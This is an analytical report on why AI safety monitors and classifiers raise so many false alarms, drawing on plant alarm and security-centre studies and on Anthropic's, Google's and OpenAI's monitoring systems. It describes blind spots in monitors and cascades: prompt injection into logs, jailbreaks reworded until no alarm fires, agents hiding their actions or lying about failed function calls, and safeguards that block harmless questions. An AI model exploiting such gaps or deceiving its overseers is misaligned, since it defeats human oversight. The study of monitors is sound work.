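The guide rates a load as likely to be over-demanding from about five alarms per ten minutes, which is the reviewer's load here. Meeting its limit for normal running would cut each reviewer's load from 240 alarms per eight-hour shift to 48, and so raise the number of reviewers needed from 4,160 to about 20,800. That probably overstates the need, because a plant operator also has to run the plant, while a reviewer has no other duties. But the reviewer would have to handle five alarms per ten minutes all day, every day, and the guide's higher limit for upsets applies only to short emergencies.

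Meeting the limits does not guarantee a correct response either. Atkinson notes that analysts doing safety studies often assume, without any real justification, that an operator will fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten, and so they count the alarm as making the plant ten times safer. An AI company that assumed its reviewers catch 90% of the dangers sent to them would also be guessing.

### Security operations centres

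Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, are closer to AI monitoring in both volume and the rarity of real incidents. Their software compares activity with rules and statistical models and raises alerts, which analysts investigate or close. Most of the rules describe known attacks, so they resemble guard models, but some tools flag unusual behaviour.

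*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. Participants confirmed that false positives were very common and that people had to check them by hand. But many of these alerts were what the paper calls benign triggers, where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a tool that attackers also use. Better-written rules cannot always remove these nuisance alarms, because recognising them requires knowledge of the organisation that is often unwritten. The 99% in the title reflects practitioners' perceptions, and the study did not measure a false alarm ratio.

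In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Limin Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that one security operations centre received between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. The organisation knew of 11 successful attacks in that time, about one for every ten million alerts. Spending two minutes on each of even 24,000 alerts a day would take 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts, so analysts cannot have read most alerts carefully.

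Many of the other alerts were benign triggers or real attacks that had failed. Whether a failed attack counts as a false alarm depends on what the alert is for. A company may want to know who is probing its network even when the attack failed and there is nothing to repair. The same ambiguity arises when a user tries to jailbreak a chatbot and the model refuses. An operator that counts refused attempts as real alarms will report much higher precision than one that counts only harmful answers.

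Yang and colleagues' figure of 11 covers only discovered attacks, so the real number may be higher. The evidence on how many alerts go uninvestigated is weaker, because it comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell security software. For example, Vectra AI, which sells a product meant to reduce alerts, reported in 2023 that analysts received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. These figures come from 2,000 analysts' answers to a questionnaire.

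Lucas Layman and William Roden (2023) ran a controlled experiment to test whether false alarms make analysts worse at their job. Participants judged simulated intrusion alarms, of which 50% were false in one group and 86% in the other. The second group took 40% longer, and their precision (the share of the alarms they called real that were real) was 47% lower. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

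The smaller share of real alarms could by itself have caused this drop in precision. Suppose an analyst correctly judges 80% of real alarms and 80% of false ones. If half the alarms are real, 80% of those the analyst escalates will be real. If only 14% are real, that figure falls to about 39%, with no change in the analyst's skill. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that the analysts stopped trying. It does suggest that human reviewers face the same base-rate problem as the detector, as Axelsson's lone security officer would have. In a service where one alarm in 111,000 is real, reviewers who wrongly escalated only 1% of false alarms would send about 10,000 cases a day to the next stage.

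### AI triage of security alerts

Security companies increasingly use machine learning to close or rank alerts before an analyst sees them. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) gives one of the better measurements of this approach. The system learns from analysts' past decisions to predict what they would do with a new alert. Over six months in a working security operations centre, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts.

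If a similar system worked equally well on the invented AI service, it would leave about 390,000 alarms a day, of which one in 44,000 would be real. Despite the large reduction, reviewing them would still take 1,620 people, which is unmanageable. The result is also unlikely to transfer, because the system depends on a long record of similar alerts that people have already judged. It can learn that a certain backup job is harmless because analysts have closed the same alert hundreds of times, but there is no such record for a danger nobody has seen. Where analysts closed real attacks by mistake, the system may also learn to repeat the mistake, and a false negative rate based on their verdicts would not count it.

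Other studies look at AI as an assistant. Ronal Singh, Shahroz Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help wording reports or understanding technical data, such as an obscure command. They rarely asked the model to decide whether an alert was real. The study doesn't show whether using the model helped them catch more attacks.

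The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested that more directly in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). It had 148 analysts investigate two alerts with or without an AI tool, and those with the tool were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which makes the tool, commissioned the study. Two alerts are also too few to show how analysts behave after weeks of accepting an AI's correct verdicts, when over-reliance would be most likely.

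AI triage also gives attackers a new target. An attacker can choose some of the text that appears in logs, such as a file name or the name a program gives itself when it contacts a website. The attacker can therefore put instructions in the logs for the language model that reads them, which is a form of prompt injection. A language model that triages flagged chatbot conversations would have the same weakness, since the user wrote part of the text.

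### Known faults, adversaries and the unforeseen

The main remedy in industrial plants is alarm rationalisation, in which engineers go through the list of alarms one at a time and ask what could go wrong, how quickly, and what the operator should do about it. They remove any alarm that needs no action. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action. Engineers can review alarms this way because they know most of the ways a pump or valve can fail.

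A novelty detector's alarm cannot meet that definition, because nobody knows in advance what the alarm will be about and so nobody can write down the right response. The operator can specify only that somebody should look. Rationalisation can still help with the guard models that run alongside the detector, since each of them targets a specific harm and could have a specific response.

Networks, unlike industrial plants, have adversaries. An intruder may use ordinary administrative tools to set off only the alerts that analysts habitually close, or create many harmless alerts to hide one that matters. AI services also have adversaries, because users who attempt jailbreaks can reword a request until it raises no alarm. But dangerous novelty can also come from an ordinary request that the model handles badly, and then there is no trail of repeated attempts like the one that often gives an intruder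 away.

Security teams also get more feedback than a novelty detector's operator can expect. When stolen data turns up for sale or a ransom note arrives, investigators can search the logs for the alerts they missed. Yang and colleagues could compare alerts with real attacks only because the organisation had kept records of 227 successful attacks over 20 years. An AI company has no comparable record of failures it has not yet imagined, and some of these, such as an assistant hiding what it has done, may leave no victim who knows to complain.

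## Can the system be designed so that false alarms stay manageable?

Operators of novelty detectors can't remove useless alarms in advance as refinery engineers do. Companies that monitor AI services have instead tried to filter alarms before they reach a person, or to reduce the burden of each false alarm. Nearly all the published results come from detectors of specified harms, such as help with chemical weapons, and apply to novelty detectors only by analogy.

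### Two checks in a row

A cascade runs a cheap check on every input and sends only the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate check. The system raises an alarm when both checks flag the input. If f₁ is the share of harmless inputs that the cheap check flags, and f₂ is the share of those flagged inputs that the costly check flags as well, the false positive rate of the whole system is

f = f₁ × f₂

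Recall multiplies in the same way.

Suppose a cheap first check and a more expensive second check would each flag 1% of harmless inputs if used alone. Out of 100 million harmless inputs, the first check flags a million and sends them to the second. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the second flags 1% of that million, leaving 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes per alarm takes about 42 reviewers. But the checks' mistakes tend to overlap. For example, both may flag a student's question about toxic gases for the same reason. If the second check flags 30% of the inputs it receives, 300,000 false alarms remain, and the operator needs 1,250 reviewers.

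It helps if the two checks miss the same dangerous inputs. If each check catches 90% of dangers, both will flag 81% of them when their misses are unrelated, and 90% when they miss the same ones. Ideally, the checks would catch the same dangers but raise false alarms on different harmless inputs. The second, more resource-intensive check runs only on inputs the first one flags, so it can't catch dangers the first one misses. Designers therefore usually set the first check to flag generously.

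### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), put two guard models around Claude. One read the user's prompt, and the other scored the reply token by token so that it could stop the reply partway. The two did not form a cascade, and either could block. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. The list permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

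The prototype held up against paid testers who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then described many more kinds of harmless content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples. With these changes and the original forbidden subjects, the refusal rate was about 1.74%, and fewer of the testers' attacks succeeded. A version that covered only chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, the better-known figure, which is about 19 of the 5,000 live conversations the researchers tested. That version also needed 23.7% more computation.

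Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by searching for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit, for example, allowed an increase of at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from the public WildChat collection. This is the full Neyman–Pearson rule, which they could follow because they had thousands of example attacks.

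Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned the design into a cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first check is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe takes almost no extra compute. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a language model trained as a classifier reads the question and answer together, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false alarms are acceptable at the first check because it sends a suspicious exchange to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it.

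The probe scores the reply at every token, so a long reply gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word would not cause a false alarm. They also heavily penalised confident mistakes on harmless text, since one flag blocks everything that follows.

For a month starting 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At 100 million inputs a day, that would be 5.5 million second checks and 50,000 refusals. The 0.05% includes both harmful and harmless queries, so it is not enough to calculate the system's precision.

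The second check upheld about one in 110 of the probe's flags, close to the 1% in the example with unrelated mistakes. But the two checks' mistakes were probably related. The researchers had tuned an earlier version of the second check to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when it read all of them. If the live version had the same rate and its flags were unrelated to the probe's, the system would have flagged only about 0.0055% of traffic. It flagged nine times as much, though some of the excess may be real misuse that both checks should catch. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a language-model classifier agree less than two language-model classifiers do. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about which attacks the cascade misses than about its false alarms.

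Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Added computation, older design = 100 | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (older design) | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

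The cascades mainly reduce computation. The classifier that read every exchange refused less traffic than the final system, but it used about 40 times as much computation. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when compared with the researchers' newer build of the older design, which refused 0.073%.

The evidence of better security is also weaker than the last column suggests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were as weak as the older design, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one in that many attempts.

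### Activation probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into live use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid here because defenders ask very similar questions. In their cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the prompts in between. Using Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, though the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one lets the probe block a harmless prompt without a check by a second model.

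When they set thresholds, the researchers weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because these are rates and attacks are rare, a single miss can still count far more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10 million were an attack, a miss would count as a million times as harmful. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 700,000 in 100 million, and 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks.

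The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, usually hundreds of thousands of tokens of code with or without a harmful request.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long prompts with attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| One version of the "MultiMax" probe | 82.1% | 0.0% |
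| Chosen probe | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Two of the probes missed nearly every attack in this unfamiliar format, and another flagged most of the harmless prompts. The chosen probe works because the researchers expected long prompts and designed for them, which they could not have done for a change they had not foreseen.

### Answers from a weaker model

A cascade still needs a way to handle inputs that both checks flag. Falling back to a less capable model disrupts the user less than a refusal and costs the operator less than a human review, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered those requests, and the system told the user.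 Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That 5% ceiling is 100 times the 0.05% of queries that the earlier cascade flagged for refusal, although the two figures cover different subjects and the ceiling counts sessions rather than queries. An operator with 100 million sessions a day would need about 20,800 reviewers to check 5% of them.

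The rule for weighing costs also favours fallbacks. In the invented service, finding one real alarm by human review costs $111,000. If the service instead falls back to a weaker answer, and each one costs the user the equivalent of ten cents, the cost per real alarm falls to about $11,000. The operator can then justify flagging inputs that are ten times less suspicious.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests that the classifier still flags. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months, and later reported cutting biology fallbacks by about 85%.

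A low average fallback rate can hide a high rate for some users. If 4% of users were biologists and every one of their sessions fell back, the average would still be under 5%. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter asked "What is protein?" and got a fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model fell back on 100% of one software benchmark, and several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model.

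Users can report false alarms only if they know about them. Anthropic first planned to weaken answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user, and Understanding AI reports that it switched to a visible fallback after public criticism. The visible version is more honest, and it also lets users complain, which is one of the few ways the operator can learn about false alarms.

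Operators can combine a cascade with a fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this arrangement for cybersecurity in Claude Opus 5. A probe reads every request, a second model judges what the probe flags, and Opus 4.8 answers instead if the second model agrees. The checks also cover files, search results and connected tools, so a document that an agent opens can trigger a fallback.

Falling back to a weaker model suits dangers that come from a model's abilities, because a model that knows less about viruses can give less help with a biological weapon. But a novelty detector is also meant to catch inputs on which the model itself behaves badly, and a weaker model may be no safer on those. It could handle an unfamiliar file format or language worse than the main model. An operator who wants to use fallbacks for novelty would first have to show that the substitute behaves better on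 strange inputs, which is hard because neither model has been tested much on them.

### One review for many alarms

Operators can also reduce the work by grouping alarms by similar input, account or session, so that a reviewer handles each group as one case. In the invented service, 900,000 of the 999,000 daily alarms come from harmless novelty. If four fifths of these fall into 500 clusters, such as a new language or a new file format, and reviewers read 20 examples from each, they read 10,000 alarms instead of 720,000. The 180,000 one-off oddities and the 99,000 alarms on familiar inputs remain, so the operator still needs about 1,200 reviewers, down from 4,160. Adding the harmless clusters to the reference data can also reduce the next day's alarms.

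Reviewers who read only a sample of each cluster can miss a dangerous alarm. An average cluster in this example has 1,440 alarms. If one of them is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a 1.4% chance of seeing it.

Grouping flags by account is better at catching people who keep trying. Suppose the detector flags 10% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, and each account sends 30 requests. If one flag is enough to open a case, the operator catches 96% of attackers and opens cases on 3% of harmless accounts. If the operator waits for two flags, it catches 82% of attackers and opens cases on 0.04% of harmless accounts.

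This calculation assumes that flags within a harmless account are unrelated, but they often aren't, because somebody who writes in Swahili does so in every message. Waiting for a second flag removes chance errors on familiar inputs but does little to reduce false alarms from harmless, unfamiliar ones. It also misses a danger that arises only once.

Grouping requires the operator to keep records. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. Some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions because of this policy.

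### Alarms that state a likelihood

A graded alarm shows how likely a danger is, instead of just being on or off, so people can put their effort where it matters. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such displays on people who had to do a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a screen indicated a signal. They found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that graded displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload.

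Graded alarms could also make people ignore low-grade alarms, including the occasional real one. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people who are told how likely an alarm is to be true may respond to fewer alarms overall but are more likely to respond to the true ones. The benefit was clearest when people were busy.

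Grades help an AI operator only to the extent that the ranking behind them is accurate. Suppose the invented detector could sort its 999,000 alarms so that the top 1,000 contained three of the nine real ones. Four or five reviewers could read those 1,000 and would find one real alarm in every 333, compared with about one in 166,000 among the rest. But a novelty detector ranks alarms by how unusual they are, and the top grade of the Mahalanobis monitor built by Feng and colleagues might well consist mostly of harmless text in Swahili.

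The operator also can't label the grades accurately without knowing the base rate. If it knew the rate, it would accurately label a typical alarm in this service "1 in 111,000", and a sensible reviewer would skip that alarm.

### Audits and planted cases

An operator can always reduce alarms by catching fewer dangers. To find out whether a design has done this, the operator has to measure what the detector and the reviewers each miss.

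An operator can estimate how many dangerous inputs the detector misses by checking a random sample of unflagged inputs, as the ASAT method does, but this estimate is weak when dangers are rare. If a sample of 10,000 contains no dangerous inputs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 30,000 missed dangers a day among 100 million inputs. Random audits can therefore reveal that a detector misses a common harm, but not that it misses a single danger a day.

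The operator can sample more heavily just below the alarm threshold and correct for this when estimating how many dangers the detector misses. This works if the missed dangers score just below the threshold. But the detector may score a lie about a failed function call as completely ordinary, so the operator also has to sample some inputs at every score.

An operator can measure reviewers more efficiently by planting test cases. In airport baggage screening, software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. An AI operator could put made-up dangerous conversations in the review queue. Real alarms in the invented service are too rare for reviewers to learn from, but five planted cases a day would give them frequent practice with feedback and take about 2% of a reviewer's time. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted cases, the operator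 could be 95% confident that their true catch rate for such cases was between about 71% and 87%.

Operators can also plant test cases before the low-compute check of a cascade to see which stage misses them. But someone has to invent these cases, so they measure recall only for dangers people have imagined. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the artificial style of the planted cases and catch those while missing real ones.

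### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI has published unusually encouraging alert counts for its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a trade-press account of OpenAI's March 2026 disclosure, reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than 1 in 20,000, set off moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate testing. No real session set off an alert at the highest level.

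The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads each session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigns a category and a severity level and sends suspicious sessions to people. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the moderate alerts, which averaged about seven a day, few enough for one person to spend an hour on each.

At the same rate, a service with 100 million sessions a day would produce at most 5,000 such alerts, which would occupy 21 reviewers at two minutes per alert. The rate may differ for the public, because employees who write code are a much narrower group. The published count also excludes alerts below moderate severity. Reading every session with a powerful model is expensive too. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service.

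A low alert count does not show how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. If the monitor caught every severe case, zero detections in 20 million sessions would put the true rate of severe cases below about 1 in 7 million. If it caught only one in ten, the upper limit would be about 1 in 670,000.

OpenAI did have one independent check: the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. Tarre does not give the number of reported cases, but if there were 30, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate on such cases below 10%. Employees can only report what they notice, so the check gives little evidence about whether the monitor would catch an agent that successfully hides what it has done. In a separate test where an agent tried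 to sabotage code, the monitor caught everything, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

### Filters trained on known harms

All these low rates come from systems that look for behaviour somebody has described in advance, in detail or in general terms. An operator who wants similarly low rates from a novelty detector might put a guard model behind it as the second, more compute-intensive check. But the guard model may then discard the inputs the novelty detector was meant to catch. For instance, it would probably clear the chatbot that lies about a failed function call, even if the novelty detector had flagged the error message.

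The table uses measurements by Feng and colleagues to show how large the loss could be. Their guard model's recall was 31.3% on average but only 0.6% on the missing-tools set, which includes such lies. The table applies these rates to the invented service, with ten dangerous inputs a day. It assumes that the guard model flags 1% of harmless inputs of every kind and that its mistakes are unrelated to the novelty detector's.

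| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Dangers flagged, of 10 | Alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector alone | 999,000 | 9.0 | 111,000 |
| Both must flag (cascade) | 9,990 | 2.8 | 3,500 |
| Both must flag, and every danger is a function-call lie | 9,990 | 0.05 | 185,000 |
| Either may flag | 1,989,000 | 9.3 | 214,000 |

On average the cascade looks like a good tradeoff, since it removes 99% of the alarms and keeps almost a third of the dangers. But for function-call lies it is worse than discarding 99% of the alarms at random, because the guard model flags these lies less often than it flags harmless conversations. The operator would see a short queue, with no sign that these lies had disappeared from it.

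Feng and colleagues propose letting either kind of detector raise the flag, which preserves recall but doubles the number of alarms. A compromise is to carry the novelty score forward, as Cunningham and colleagues do with their probe's score, so that a very strange input stays flagged even if the guard model finds nothing wrong. This would also keep very strange but harmless inputs flagged.

A better reply to the objection is to use a general-purpose language model as the compute-heavy check and ask it an open question, such as whether the assistant did anything the user would object to. The Gemini results give this some support. On long prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of attacks while the simple linear probe missed 99%, although the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55%. But the model was used to detect cyberattacks, and only the format of the prompts was new to the probes. OpenAI's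 monitor is closer to what a novelty detector needs, because it checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. Nobody has published its recall on failures its designers did not anticipate, and a monitor from the same developer as the agent may share the agent's blind spots.

Audits can recover part of what a guard model discards. In the cascade above, the guard model discards about 989,000 of the novelty detector's alarms a day, including six of the nine real ones. Ten reviewers who read 2,400 of the discarded alarms a day, chosen at random, would see a real one about every 67 days, compared with about every 11 years if they read 2,400 random inputs a day from all traffic. The novelty detector is therefore useful for choosing what to audit, even if it raises far too many alarms to review. The advantage would be smaller with present detectors. At the rates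 Feng and colleagues measured for their guard model with both novelty scores added, reviewers who read 2,400 of its alarms a day would see a real one about every seven months. They would also have to recognise it, and each one they recognised could become a training example for the guard model.

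## Does commercial pressure loosen detectors?

Even if a detector is well designed, the company that runs it can change its settings at any time. It has a reason to loosen them, because false alarms irritate paying users immediately, while missed dangers may never come to light. The best-documented AI case is Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 between June and November 2026. Fable's classifiers are guard models, so the case is only an analogy for novelty detectors, but customers would presumably complain about a novelty detector's false alarms too.

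### Three ways to block less

Suppose a service receives 125 real attack requests a week and blocks 10,000 requests as possible help with cyberattacks. It could remove 4,000 of those blocks in any of three ways. It could change its policy to allow some requests it used to block, improve the detector so that harmless and harmful requests get more distinct scores, or make the detector less sensitive by raising its threshold, which lets through harmless and harmful requests alike.

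| | Ordinary coding blocked | Searches for software flaws blocked | Attacks blocked, of 125 | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Permit most searches for flaws | 5,000 | 900 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Improve the detector | 1,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Lower the sensitivity | 2,500 | 3,430 | 70 | 6,000 |

The company could announce 40% fewer blocks after any of these changes, but lowering sensitivity cuts recall from 80% to 56%. Real attacks are probably a much smaller share of blocks than in the table, which makes the total number of blocks even less informative. If one block in 10,000 were a real attack, the detector could stop catching attacks altogether and the total would fall by only 0.01%.

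Permitting more can raise the risk without changing recall. Recall stays at 80% in the second row because searching for flaws no longer counts as dangerous, but the risk has still risen if some of the people searching are attackers.

It is hard to permit more kinds of input without also making a novelty detector less sensitive. An operator permits a harmless novelty by adding examples of it to the reference data. The Swahili experiment suggested that the detector then discounts everything in that direction, including dangerous inputs in the same language or format.

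### From launch to suspension

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it wrote that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic's wish to release early thus caused many of the false alarms that customers later complained about.

Tests at launch gave encouraging results on how often the classifiers missed harmful requests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them. During these tests, though, the classifiers were set so cautiously that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. Understanding AI reports that the same question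 got a normal answer soon afterwards.

The fiercest complaints concerned Anthropic's plan to weaken some answers about AI development without telling the user, although the company estimated that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (Willison, 2026). The day after launch, Anthropic responded to the pressure by making the restriction visible, but did not remove it. In November its head of product and community communication, Edwin Arbus, said that hiding the limits had been a mistake, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026).

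On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI models.

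Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the Amazon finding. Less capable models, including Anthropic's own, could identify the same software flaws, and the requests fell within the classifier's deliberate safety margin, so they were probably harmless. Although Anthropic considered the reported technique low-risk, it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

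### From August to November

The 85% cut in biology fallbacks came on 7 August. The company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier allowed health questions and more clinical tasks but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a rewrite rather than a removal, despite "loosens" in its headline. Both descriptions are defensible, because Anthropic permitted more and says the new classifier is better at telling harmless from ambiguous requests. Anthropic's illustration of the change shows the boundary moving into the old safety margin. If the retrained classifier still confuses some harmful requests with harmless ones, that move lowers recall.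 Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but that phrase could describe a recall of 99% or 90%.

Even after the cut, Anthropic's descriptions of it differed. In August the 85% referred to all biology fallbacks, but in September it referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August version is right, the dual-use research that stayed forbidden made up at most 15% of biology fallbacks at launch.

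The next reduction came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and, as a separate measure, about 60% fewer interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Part of the drop came from letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, though not write programs that exploit them. In June Anthropic had classed such searches as ambiguous and blocked them deliberately, so counting those blocks later as false positives overstates how much the classifier improved. Anthropic does not say how much of the 60% comes from the new permission.

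There is a good safety argument for the new permission, because people who maintain software need to find its flaws before attackers do. The page reports no recall figure for either version, but it says that Anthropic's own tests, two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan found no critical-severity jailbreak.

Some remaining false alarms were errors. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes Fable 5.1 treating a request to log in to a cloud server as a high-risk activity, even though Fable had set up the account itself. A detector could stop making that mistake without missing any additional attacks.

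Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced a faster and cheaper model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These figures are consistent if about three quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. Penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research remained blocked, much as in September, so most of the reduction presumably came from a better detector or lower sensitivity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

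| 2026 | What Anthropic changed | How it changed the number of blocks | What it reported about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launched with a wide safety margin | High sensitivity, most biology forbidden | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More sensitive to one technique | Over 99% of uses of that technique blocked |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Permitted more, retrained; effect on sensitivity unclear | Still "generally" triggers |
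| 1 September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions | Permitted searches for flaws; says detector is more precise | No critical-severity jailbreak found |
| 9 November | About 55% fewer blocks than in September | Better detector, lower sensitivity or both | As robust as Fable 5.1 |

If the percentages can be multiplied, biology blocks in November were about 9% of their level at launch, and cyber blocks were about 16% of their level before September. Both figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different sets of products.

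The claims about robustness cover less than recall does. They describe how hard it is for skilled attackers to get past the classifier, whereas recall also counts dangerous requests that people send without disguising them. A failure to find a severe jailbreak is stronger evidence of robustness if the testers tried longer. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues reported both the refusal rate and the number of serious vulnerabilities per million attempts for each of their four systems. The same two figures for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 would show whether misses rose as blocks fell.

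### How much of this was commercial?

Anthropic presents Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes no customer who left, but Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions. Axios reported that observers expected Anthropic to file soon for a stock-market listing. Blocks also lower the scores that companies advertise. On one test of computer use, Fable 5 and 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened.

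The clearest concession was on data retention rather than classifiers, so it would not appear in a count of blocks. At launch, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all traffic. In September, it let eligible business customers use Fable with no retention until a new monitoring system, which stores records in the customer's own cloud storage, was ready. Help Net Security reports that this system was still in a private trial in November. Until those customers adopt it, Anthropic presumably has less evidence about both its misses and its false alarms on their traffic.

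Other evidence suggests that Anthropic did not simply give in to customers. It promised at launch to narrow the classifiers, before anybody had complained, and it has kept the most sensitive requests blocked. It also chose to verify some users instead of loosening the rules for everyone. Approved security professionals and biologists can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards for their field. This may also improve precision for the public model, because once legitimate virologists have moved to Mythos, a flagged virology question is more likely to come from somebody dangerous. The benefit depends on the vetting, because an attacker who gets through it faces weaker checks.

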